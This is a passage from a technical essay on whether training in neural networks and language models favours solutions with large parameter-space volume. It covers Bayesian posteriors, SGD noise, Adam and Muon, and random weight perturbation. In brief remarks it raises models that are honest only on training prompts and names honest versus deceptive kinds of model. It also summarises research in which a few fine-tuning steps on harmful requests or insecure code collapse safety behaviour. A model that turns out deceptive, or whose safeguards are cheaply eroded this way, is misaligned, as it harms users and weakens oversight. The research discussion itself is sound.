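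A Bayesian posterior depends only on which data came in, so reading the same data again would not change it. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 million to 361 million weights for up to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Biderman and colleagues likewise found no sign of harm when Pythia models began a second epoch on the deduplicated Pile. Since a second reading helps so much, one pass also leaves these models far from the posterior for the text they have seen. Repeated training behaves more like a cold posterior, which counts each token several times.

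Further repetition brings back the gap between training and test performance. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per weight. Of the multi-epoch runs that could be compared with a one-epoch run on the same data, about a quarter did worse on held-out text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) supports the broader pattern with theory for linear regression and experiments on language models.

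Later stages of training can look more like the small-network experiments. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on long examples of worked reasoning can work better with many epochs on a small set than with one pass over a larger set. One of its comparisons repeated just 200 examples. So the one-pass calculation applies to pretraining but may not describe how a finished assistant acquired its behavior.

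### The order of the data

The posterior doesn't depend on the order of the training text, because multiplying the same probabilities in a different order gives the same product. Any effect of order on the final model is part of the density term.

Such effects can be large. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one portion of the text many times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, with the text and the number of repetitions held fixed. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.3 nats per token, more than 400 times the figure for Pythia 31M. This schedule was extreme, but *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports an effect from a more ordinary one, in which models that saw selected text in order of difficulty did better than those that saw it shuffled.

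The overall course of training is more stable. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models trained with random ordering and with three orderings by linguistic difficulty. All passed through the same sequence of phases, and the differences narrowed in larger models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines which kinds of text contributed most and least at each stage, using Pythia models retrained with different random starting weights and data orders. The main patterns persisted, although data order may have caused somewhat more variation than the starting weights. Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in training did not affect whether the model memorised it.

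These results make it unlikely that shuffling the text differently would produce a radically different model. They do less to rule out an effect of order in near-ties, where even a small effect would matter as much as volume. None of these studies compared rare behaviours across data orders.

### What an unfinished run reflects

A run that stops early may reveal which skills a model learns fastest, and that order is fairly consistent across models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They recorded when each model passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order in which models passed the tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, even across families trained on different data. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic came late. The consistency disappeared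 when the researchers measured accuracy relative to each model's best score.

Learning simple things first fits the volume hypothesis, since a posterior also moves from simple solutions to more accurate, complex ones as data accumulate. But it fits an explanation based on learning speed equally well. Many of the later tasks combined earlier ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it, and we would expect a model to learn the parts first under either explanation.

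A quadratic bowl shows why the effects of gradient descent and volume are hard to separate. Let h be the curvature in some direction, and let one unit of training time stand for one token. If the starting weights have a spread of 1, gradient descent reduces that spread to exp(−ht) after time t, while the posterior after n tokens has a spread of 1/√(1 + nh).

| Curvature × amount of training | Spread after gradient descent | Spread of the posterior |
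|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 71% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 10% |

Training and Bayesian updating both settle the weights along the steep directions of the loss first and barely change them along the shallowest. An unfinished run matches the posterior in the shallowest directions simply because training has not got that far, so the weights there still follow the initialisation distribution. The mismatch is greatest in the directions that training has already settled. This argument assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which real networks do not have. In a real network, an early step along a steep direction can determine which low-loss region the rest of the run explores.

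Stopping time can also change behaviour. In Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy on some tasks began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text only after 65,000 of the 143,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues' transformers show the effect more clearly. With a list of intermediate length, stopping early gives a model that handles unfamiliar rules well, while continuing gives one that handles them badly despite its lower training loss. The solution the posterior favours also changes as data accumulate, but training need not switch at the same point. A language model's behaviour could therefore depend on whether such a switch happened before its fixed token budget ran out.

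## Do Adam and other adaptive optimizers still favour large volumes?

When two kinds of model have the same loss, which one training finds depends on their volumes and on the optimizer's biases. Most of the theory that links training to volume concerns SGD, whose noise can act like heat and spread the weights over the low-loss regions. Developers instead train large language models with Adam or Muon, which rescale each step. Transformers trained with different optimizers differ measurably, but the published comparisons don't show whether their volumes differ.

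### Gradient noise as heat

A particle in a warm fluid rolls downhill while molecules knock it about, and in the long run it spends more time in a wide valley than in a narrow one of the same depth. Langevin dynamics treats the weights in the same way. Each step moves them downhill and adds a random kick:

w_new = w − ε∇C(w) + √(2εT) z

Here C(w) is the loss summed over the training set, ε is the step size, T is the temperature, and z is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve for each weight. If the steps are small, the distribution of the weights eventually stops changing and settles into the stationary distribution

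p(w) ∝ exp(−C(w)/T)

At T = 1, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior if C includes a term for the prior. The probability that the weights are in a given region is proportional to the integral of exp(−C/T) over that region, so it depends on the region's width as well as its depth.

In this example, C is the earlier loss with a wide and a narrow minimum, and w is kept between 0 and 10. Plain gradient descent reached the wide minimum in 40% of runs. Langevin dynamics at a temperature of 0.01 would eventually spend 80% of its time there, which equals the wide minimum's share of the low-loss volume. But this could take a very long time, because the time needed to cross a ridge grows roughly as exp(height/T), which is about 10^17 for this ridge. At a temperature of 0.1, crossings are easy, but the weight spends so much time on the long slope above the narrow minimum that it is on the wide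 side only 60% of the time. Sudden cooling would leave that share at 60%.

Each batch gives SGD a slightly wrong gradient, and these errors act much like the random kicks in Langevin dynamics. Smith and Le define a noise scale, εN/B, for learning rate ε, N training examples and batches of B examples. If the errors had the same variance c in every direction and at every point, SGD would follow Langevin dynamics at a temperature of cεN/(2B), which rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, also raises the temperature, by a factor of ten at the common setting of 0.9. In a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the batch size with the best test accuracy rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as expected if their ratio controls the outcome.

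### Uneven noise breaks the match

The noise in real networks is not the same in every direction. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated what SGD samples from in that case. They assume that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance G stays constant near the minimum, that steps are small, and that the loss there is a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix A. The stationary distribution is then Gaussian, with a covariance Σ that satisfies

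ΣA + AΣ = (ε/B) G

If A and G have the same axes, the variance along an axis with curvature h and noise variance g is εg/(2Bh), while the posterior variance is 1/(Nh). The two match along every axis only if g is the same for all of them.

The table shows the standard deviation of the weights in each direction of a bowl with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, given 10,000 training examples. In the last column, the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, and the learning rate comes from Mandt and colleagues' formula for bringing SGD as close as possible to the posterior.

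| Direction | Posterior | SGD with even noise | SGD with noise proportional to curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| Shallow | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0014 |

When noise is stronger in the steep direction than in the shallow one, SGD spreads equally in both. Its spread is then 1.4 times too wide in the steep direction and seven times too narrow in the shallow one, and no learning rate corrects both. Scherlis and Belrose reject the Bayesian version of the hypothesis for the same reason, even for SGD with noise, because noise is in fact stronger in steep directions.

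Uneven noise could support the volume hypothesis through its effect on which region the weights settle in. The noise is stronger in a sharp minimum than in a flat one, so the weights leave the sharp one more easily. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, cites analyses suggesting that SGD therefore finds flat minima exponentially faster than it would with even noise. The density term would then favour the same regions as volume does.

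But noise that vanishes along flat directions can also trap the weights. The post tests this on loss functions of one or two weights. In one of them, the loss is zero along a whole line, and one point on the line is flatter than the rest. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates at that point. When the loss rose quadratically away from the line, noise kept pushing SGD off it, and the gradient slowly moved the weights toward the flattest point. When the loss rose as the fourth power, which is flatter near the line, the noise died out there and the runs stayed where they were, even though no barrier blocked them. In a one-dimensional case with two very flat minima, no run ever moved from the less flat minimum to the flatter one. These models are far simpler than a neural network, but they show that SGD's noise can die out where volume is greatest.

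### A posterior corrected for access

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to account for such traps in *Almost Bayesian*, presented at ICLR 2026. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, with the low-loss weights as the pores. In their experiments, the distance the weights had moved late in training grew more slowly than the square root of time, the rate for ordinary diffusion.

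Suppose that SGD reaches a steady state within some region, and that D measures how fast the weights diffuse there. The steady-state distribution is then

p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D)

where L is the average loss and γ is the strength of the gradient's pull. This is a tempered posterior, meaning one at a temperature other than 1. D depends on the local learning coefficient, which describes how much low-loss volume there is, and on a second exponent, the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly SGD can spread through it. The temperature therefore varies from region to region, and SGD ends up more often than the posterior would in places it can easily reach.

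To test this, they trained 500 small networks with SGD to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD solutions with its share under Langevin sampling. SGD favoured one cluster more than the sampler did, but the shares agreed almost exactly after the correction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the correction's length scale to make the theory fit the same SGD runs. They also started the sampler from SGD's best solutions, so it was unlikely to find large regions that SGD had missed.

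Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory covers plain SGD with large batches and a small learning rate, and it requires the spectral dimension to be no larger than the local learning coefficient. They took three small language models already trained on children's stories and continued training them with SGD, and all three met this condition. With Adam, the smallest model did not meet it, with a spectral dimension of 36.6 and a coefficient of 32. They expect their theory to be a special case of one that includes Adam.

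### Do large training runs reach a steady state?

A pretraining run is unlikely to get close to a stationary distribution. In a quadratic bowl, SGD with learning rate ε needs about 1/(εh) steps to settle along a direction with curvature h. If it ran for 143,000 steps, as the Pythia models did, at a learning rate of 0.001, it would not settle along directions with curvature much below 0.007. Most directions in a large trained network have curvature close to zero. Crossing between regions can take exponentially longer, as it did in the example with the ridge.

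Developers also lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which reduces the random movement of the weights before they have had time to spread. The posterior sharpens with every new batch of text, so the target distribution keeps changing. Hennick and De Baerdemacker point out that even a small steady drift in the weights rules out a stationary distribution unless something confines the weights. Their tests on language models tracked how far the weights moved over 1,000 further steps, which doesn't show whether the weights had spread over the available volume.

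Without a steady state, noise cannot make training follow volume. This fits Vyas and colleagues' finding that small-batch noise had little lasting effect on the function learned in a single pass over the data. The basin and weak versions could still be true without any noise, because the starting weights follow the initialisation distribution and training could take them to each low-loss region roughly in proportion to that region's size.

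### What Adam and weight decay do

Plain SGD is rarely an option for language models. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring models on a public index, and every disclosed pretraining optimizer among them is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) reports that SGD did clearly worse than Adam when each trained a language model with 160 million weights on the same 3.2 billion tokens. Using only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient closed 96% of the gap in perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token). *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) surveys explanations for SGD's weakness. One is that many words are rare, and another is that the loss has very different curvatures in different parts of a transformer, so no single learning rate suits them all.

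Adam gives each weight its own step size. At every step it does the following for each weight:

1. Compute the gradient g on the current batch.
2. Update a running average m of the gradients, for example to 0.9m + 0.1g.
3. Update a running average v of the squared gradients, for example to 0.999v + 0.001g².
4. Scale up both averages early in training, because they start at zero.
5. Change the weight by −η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate. (A tiny constant added to √v prevents division by zero.)

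If one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another has one of 0.001, SGD moves the first 10,000 times as far as the second. Adam moves both by about η, because m/√v is close to 1 for each.

AdamW adds weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With SGD, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, and a Bayesian would read that penalty as a Gaussian prior. AdamW leaves the shrinkage out of the division by √v. Writing κ for the strength of the decay, its full step is

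−η(m/√v + κw) = −(η/√v)(m + κ√v w)

AdamW's update is a rescaled step on a loss whose penalty for each weight is proportional to √v, where v is the running average of that weight's squared gradient. AdamW therefore acts as if the prior were narrower for weights with larger gradients. Volumes measured under the initialisation distribution don't include this effect.

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the matrix's gradients, then adjusts the result so that the update is about equally strong in all the directions in which the matrix can act. Developers usually train the remaining weights, such as biases, with AdamW.

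### Does Adam undo part of the volume bias?

Scherlis and Belrose argue that adaptive optimizers lose some of the benefit of volume. They compare Adam to natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much the network's predictions change rather than how far the weights move. Such a method works almost directly on functions, so it partly reverses the uneven parameter-to-function map that gives simple functions their large volumes.

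A network with one weight w and output z = w³ shows how this could happen. The weights between −0.1 and 0.1 make up 10% of the range from −1 to 1, but their outputs cover only 0.1% of the output range. Gradient descent on w moves slowly through this stretch because changing w hardly changes z. Natural gradient descent takes longer steps there and crosses it as quickly as any other stretch of outputs of the same length, so it is less likely to end there. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this explains why Adam often generalises worse than SGD. They place sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat regions and trains more slowly, at the opposite extreme.

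Mandt and colleagues prove that multiplying each gradient by the suitably scaled inverse of the noise covariance makes SGD sample from the exact posterior. Near a well-fitted minimum, that covariance is about the same as the matrix that natural gradient descent inverts. So where the loss is quadratic, natural gradient descent reproduces the posterior, even though Scherlis and Belrose expect it to lose the most volume bias.

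Both can be right, because Mandt and colleagues describe how the weights spread within one region, whereas Scherlis and Belrose are concerned with which functions training reaches. Adam's spread within a region falls between SGD's and the posterior's, because Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. In the two-direction example, dividing each step by the square root of the noise variance gives standard deviations of about 0.0013 and 0.0043, compared with 0.001 and 0.01 for the posterior and 0.0014 in both directions for SGD. Adam could therefore be closer to the posterior than SGD is within a region, while being less faithful to volume across regions.

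The small-network experiments limit how much volume bias Adam can lose, at least on easy tasks. Mingard and colleagues found that Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop all broadly agreed with the posterior, which should not have happened if rescaling gradients removed much of the volume bias. Switching between the four made slight but measurable differences to how often training found each function. But the posterior probabilities in those tasks could vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so an optimizer could have weakened the preference for large volumes considerably without changing which functions training found most often. If two language models had nearly equal posterior probabilities, a much smaller loss of volume bias could change which one training favours.

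Hennick and De Baerdemacker also ran Adam and SGD on MNIST under many settings. Adam's average test accuracy was lower (90.4% against 94.1%), as expected from the natural-gradient argument. But its average local learning coefficient was also lower (3.1 against 12.5), which normally indicates more volume. The runs weren't matched for loss, and the coefficients varied widely. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also suspect that the coefficient, as usually defined, suits SGD's geometry but not Adam's.

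### Comparisons in transformers

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 small on web text with AdamW and with Muon. Muon reached a loss of 2.974 nats per token and AdamW reached 3.010. The weight matrices of the two models differed much more than their losses did. The stable rank, a rough count of the directions in which a matrix acts strongly, averaged 115 with Muon and 66 with AdamW. The AdamW model also had more values close to zero among those passed between layers.

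Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the update rules. Each rule limits step size differently, which they argue acts as a constraint on the network's internal values. If so, the differences belong in the density term.

The two models also differed more on unfamiliar text. The table uses their losses before any fine-tuning.

| Text | AdamW | Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, as in training | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
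| Instructions | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| Mathematics questions | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |
| Programming tasks | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |

The gap was seven to nine times as large on the other three kinds of text. Similarly, in image networks, SGD and posterior sampling agreed less on degraded photographs. However, a gap of 0.036 nats per token adds up to 36 million nats over a billion tokens, so these models were not tied. Part of the larger gap may be due to Muon's model being better.

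Fine-tuning allows a closer comparison of optimizers. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on each of the three new kinds of text, and compared how much worse it had become on web text by the time it reached a given loss on the new task. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well, but forgot much more than models that reached the same loss with AdamW or Muon. Fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining always gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. AdamW also did best when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights, on mathematics. So optimizers that reach the same loss on the training text can leave a model with different abilities on other text.

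*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares flatness directly by measuring the Fisher trace, which at a well-fitted minimum equals the sum of the curvatures in all directions. On each of four datasets, the model fine-tuned with Muon ended at a flatter minimum than the one fine-tuned with AdamW and scored higher on IFEval, a general test of instruction following. Across the eight models, IFEval scores correlated more strongly with flatness than with loss (absolute rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.36), though eight models is a small sample.

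A minimum can be flatter by this measure and still have a smaller volume. The trace is the sum of the curvatures, so the steepest directions dominate it, but the volume of a quadratic bowl depends on their product. A bowl with curvatures of 100 and 1 has a trace of 101, and one with curvatures of 40 and 40 has a trace of 80. The second has the lower trace but only a quarter of the volume. In a large model, the many shallow directions could affect the volume more than the steep ones that dominate the trace.

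The same work offers some evidence for heat in models with eight billion weights. The trace fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, as the theory of SGD predicts. The effect was strong when all the weights were trainable and weak when only small added matrices were. At equal loss, however, flatness didn't reliably predict how well the models did on the tasks they were trained on.

### What each version predicts at equal loss

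The three versions of the volume hypothesis make different predictions for two optimizers that start from the same distribution, use the same prior and reach the same loss.

| Version | Prediction | Evidence from transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Final weights have the same distribution under both optimizers | Differences in stable rank count against it, although the losses were not quite equal |
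| Basin | Each low-loss region gets the same share of runs, though weights may differ within a region | A test would need many runs with each optimizer |
| Weak | The same kind of model usually results, with somewhat different odds | The comparisons cover abilities, not kinds such as honest and deceptive |

The natural-gradient argument also implies that, at equal loss, sharpness-aware minimisation should find the most volume, followed by SGD and then Adam. Muon is harder to rank because it equalises steps more thoroughly than Adam does, which should reduce the volume it finds, yet its fine-tuned minima were flatter. *Beyond the Black Box* reports that Muon favours solutions with large margins, by a measure based on how strongly each weight matrix can stretch its input. This preference could make a network generalise well without giving it a large volume, so good performance after Muon training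 is weak evidence for the volume hypothesis.

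## What happens when training starts from a pretrained model?

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, or training it further on sample answers or with rewards for good ones. Fine-tuning starts from one trained network, so the relevant solutions are those around the pretrained weights rather than those described by the initialisation distribution. Random changes to a large model's weights improve its benchmark scores surprisingly often, which suggests that better solutions take up a large volume near the pretrained weights. But random changes to the output of a model whose weights stay fixed bring most of the same gains, and fine-tuning easily finds some behaviours that random search never finds.

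### Volume around a trained point

The obvious substitute for the initialisation distribution is the pretrained weights θ₀ with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight. The volume of a set of networks is then the share of these noisy copies that belong to it. For fine-tuning, the weak version of the volume hypothesis becomes the claim that if one kind of network is much more common than another among the noisy copies that do well on the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning should usually produce that kind. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) suggests something close to this, treating pretrained weights as a distribution over models.

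Measuring basin volume under a distribution centred on the pretrained weights θ₀ is harder to defend than measuring it under the initialisation distribution. Training from scratch starts with a random draw from the initialisation distribution, but fine-tuning starts at θ₀ itself. The width σ of the distribution around θ₀ is therefore arbitrary, and the volumes depend on it.

The density term also no longer starts at zero. Fine-tuning runs from the same model all begin at θ₀ and differ only in details such as the order of the examples, so any match with the prior would have to come from training. Gradient noise is unlikely to produce that match, because even pretraining is probably too short and fine-tuning is much shorter.

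Suppose a network has two weights and the fine-tuning data require only that their sum rise by 1. Plain gradient descent raises each weight by 0.5, because the loss has the same slope in both. Guess and check around the starting point also raises each by 0.5 on average, but individual draws vary. With σ = 0.5, the first weight rises by at least 0.1 more than the second in about 44% of the draws that fit, which never happens under gradient descent. If some untested behaviour depends on the difference between the weights, guess and check therefore produces networks that differ in that behaviour. In any model whose output is linear in its weights, plain gradient descent from θ₀ always ends at the average of the guess-and-check posterior.

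### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

Another Bayesian account of fine-tuning doesn't involve volume. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the new probability to the old one over the answers that the new model gives. For each prompt x, training tries to maximise

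average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the original model's distribution over answers, π is the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the reward for answer y and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. If the original model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a bad one 90%, the good answer earns 1 more in reward, and β is 0.5, then the odds of the good answer rise by a factor of e², and its probability becomes 45%. Gan and Isola cite this reading of KL-penalised methods as reweighting what the pretrained model already does.

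The prior here is a distribution over answers, so it makes no difference how much of parameter space produces them. Both accounts could be true, because the formula determines the best answers only for the prompts used in training, one prompt at a time. A model that is honest everywhere and one that is honest only on the training prompts could both reach the optimum exactly. Which one training produces depends on how the weights connect one prompt to another, and volume could matter there.

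The formula also describes the goal of training better than its result. Gan and Isola set β to 0.001 in the reinforcement learning runs they used for comparison. At the optimum, a reward difference of 1 would multiply the odds by e^1000, nearly erasing the prior's preferences among answers. A run of a few hundred steps stops far short of that optimum.

### Stable regions in models with billions of weights

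Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of chat models and tested their general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Alibaba, noise of 0.001 per weight left the safety score at 100%. Noise of 0.0015 left mathematics at 84% and general knowledge at 76%, the same as without noise. The scores collapsed with more noise. Coding, for example, fell from 88% to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

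Larger models tolerated more noise. The 0.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 had no clear flat region, and the 32-billion-weight version's region was nearly twice as wide as the seven-billion-weight version's. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute widths, because different parts of the paper give the noise scale for the safety region as 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03.

Chen and colleagues describe the regions as nested. They say pretraining creates a wide region of basic ability, and alignment tuning then creates nearby, often narrower regions for safety, mathematics and coding. The safety region was as wide as the basic one in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but much narrower in an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model. All three models had already undergone alignment tuning, so the widths don't show which stage of training created which region. In a separate experiment, the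 stable region of a small GPT-2 model widened steadily during pretraining.

The flat floor arises partly because benchmarks score answers as right or wrong. Noise can change a model's probabilities without changing its answer, and the surface was smooth, with no flat floor, on benchmarks that score probabilities. Networks within one stable region can therefore have quite different losses. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the effect, because noise often changed the wording of an answer while the final result stayed correct.

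They also used gradients to search for the most damaging direction. In every model, the smallest step they plotted along it destroyed all the measured abilities. This is compatible with a wide stable region, because random noise hardly moves the weights along any one direction chosen in advance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight moves seven billion weights a total distance of about 251 (0.003 × √7,000,000,000), but only about 0.003 along such a direction.

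Fine-tuning follows gradients, so it can find steep directions that random noise misses. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for ten steps on harmful requests. When they moved the weights along the resulting direction, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived. A run on this dataset moved the weights by only 0.07, less than a three-thousandth of the distance that random noise covers. They also compared the gradients from code with hidden security flaws and from secure code. General knowledge was about equally robust along both, but safety failed sooner along the gradient from the flawed code. They offer this as an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

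Wider regions seem to help a model keep what it has learned. When Chen and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 with random noise added to its weights at each step, the model's stable region became wider. Fine-tuning on chat data then raised its loss on web text from 2.97 to 3.37 nats per token, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 after ordinary pretraining. This is evidence about which abilities survive fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is more likely to reach new solutions with more volume.

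### How often does random noise improve a model?

In March 2026, Gan and Isola reported that many noisy copies of a large model do better than the original on a given task. They define solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m]

where s is the score on the task, m is the required improvement, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. Solution density is a share of volume, unlike the density term in the weak version.

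In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, solution density at a σ of 0.005 rose steadily with model size. This held for every margin tested, including an improvement of five percentage points. In a test with 500 noisy copies of each model, the share that at least matched the original on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

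Most of the better copies were specialised. Across seven tasks in mathematics, coding, writing and chemistry, a copy that improved on one task often got worse on another, and this specialisation increased with model size. A pretrained model can therefore be in a flat region of its overall loss even though its score on each task varies across nearby weights.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, random noise produced no useful predictions. After pretraining on several types of curve, different noisy copies of the network continued a curve in different ways, and some were right. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted straight lines almost perfectly, and noise couldn't improve it. This suggests that the variety of the pretraining data matters, but Gan and Isola leave open whether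 it explains the effect in language models.

### Random guessing as a training method

Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method without gradients, which they call RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, and add random noise of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the 50 best copies.
4. On a new question, let all 50 answer and take the most common answer.

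They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, using the same amount of training compute. The table shows accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights. MATH-500 contains competition problems, MBPP contains short programming tasks, and the USPTO task is to classify chemical reactions.

| Task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
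| Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 89.5% |
| MATH-500 | 60.6% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 73.7% |
| MBPP | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| USPTO | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 43.0% |

The comparison favours RandOpt because it takes a vote over 50 models, while PPO and GRPO give a single answer. With a vote over 50 answers, models trained with the standard methods also reached about 79% on Countdown, and the gaps between methods shrank as training went on. The single best noisy copy did much worse than the 50 combined, but still better than the original model.

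Some of the gain was also superficial. Gan and Isola found that 19.0 percentage points of Qwen2.5-3B's improvement on GSM8K came from copies putting a correct answer in the required format, and 12.3 came from copies correctly answering problems that the original had got wrong. GRPO's gains also came from both sources.

RandOpt is the closest method to guess and check that anyone has run on models with billions of weights, because it selects among independent random draws. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that, with enough draws, the copies RandOpt keeps follow the original noise distribution restricted to copies that score above a threshold. This is the posterior that guess and check samples from when the prior is centred on θ₀.

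But RandOpt depends on pretraining. It scored close to zero on Countdown when it started from untrained weights, whatever the model size, and it also failed with a pretrained GPT-2 of 0.1 billion weights. Its success therefore provides no evidence that competent language models have a large volume among random networks. Its test is also looser, since a copy only has to be among the best 1%, while the small-network experiments required a perfect fit to the training data.

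### How much of the density is tolerance of noise?

Solution density at a margin of zero is a weak measure. If noise changes some of a model's answers without making it better or worse on average, about half the noisy copies will score at least as well as the original, even if none has gained any real ability. The largest model's shares of 60% and 64%, which include exact ties, are not far above half.

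The smallest model's figure was probably 0% because the noise was too strong for it. All the models received noise of 0.005, and Chen and colleagues found that even the seven-billion-weight model lost half its coding score at that level. With the milder noise in RandOpt, random guessing raised the smallest model's GSM8K score from 39.9% to 54.1%. Larger models' greater tolerance of noise, which Chen and colleagues measured, could therefore account for much of the rise in density with scale.

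Larger margins are more informative, but they are sensitive to how much scores vary. If the changes in score follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, then

δ(m) = Φ(−m/τ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. For an improvement of five points, the density is 0.6% when τ is two points and 11% when τ is four. Noise that merely doubled the variation in scores would make solutions look 17 times as dense.

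Selecting the best noisy copies also inflates the measured gain. When Dufour and colleagues repeated the search with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, the best copy gained 11 points on the examples used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones. The best of several thousand random scores is usually about three and a half standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is three points, about what they found when they added noise to some single parts of the model, selection alone would produce a gain of ten or eleven points. On 200 new questions, pairs of selected copies averaged 69.7%, pairs of random noisy copies 69.4%, and the original model 67.7%. Most of the small gain on new questions therefore came from adding random noise rather than from choosing the best copies.

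### The same gains from a frozen model

In October 2026, Dufour and colleagues showed that most of RandOpt's gains don't require changing the weights. They left the model frozen and added a random number to each token's logit, the raw score that determines its probability. Each variant had its own random numbers for every question and every position in the answer. They then selected the best variants and combined their answers by voting, as before.

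Adding noise to the logits raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3% with 1,000 variants. Adding noise to the weights reached 74.7% with 1,000 variants and 80.7% with 5,000. The table uses 1,000 variants for logit noise and 5,000 for weight noise. It also includes a simpler method, which takes a vote among 50 answers to each question, drawn from the original model by ordinary random sampling.

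| Task | Original model | Weight noise | Logit noise | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| MBPP | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| USPTO | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

Dufour and colleagues also reran the comparison with Gan and Isola's own code and 5,000 variants of each type. The two kinds of noise gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise was better in three and worse in three.

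The most damaging result is that sampling and voting scored 92.0% on Countdown with Dufour and colleagues' code, while weight noise scored 91.8%. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for sampling and voting, which made RandOpt's 85.0% look like evidence of something special in the weights. Selection still mattered in some weaker models. With Dufour and colleagues' code, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 24.9% on Countdown with voting alone, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with logit noise.

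Other tests also found little sign of a cluster of experts around the pretrained weights. The noise vectors of the 50 best copies were almost exactly as unrelated as those of random copies. Averaging the weights of selected copies gave 62.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the original model. Changing only one component in the model's first layer kept at least 85% of the gain on Countdown.

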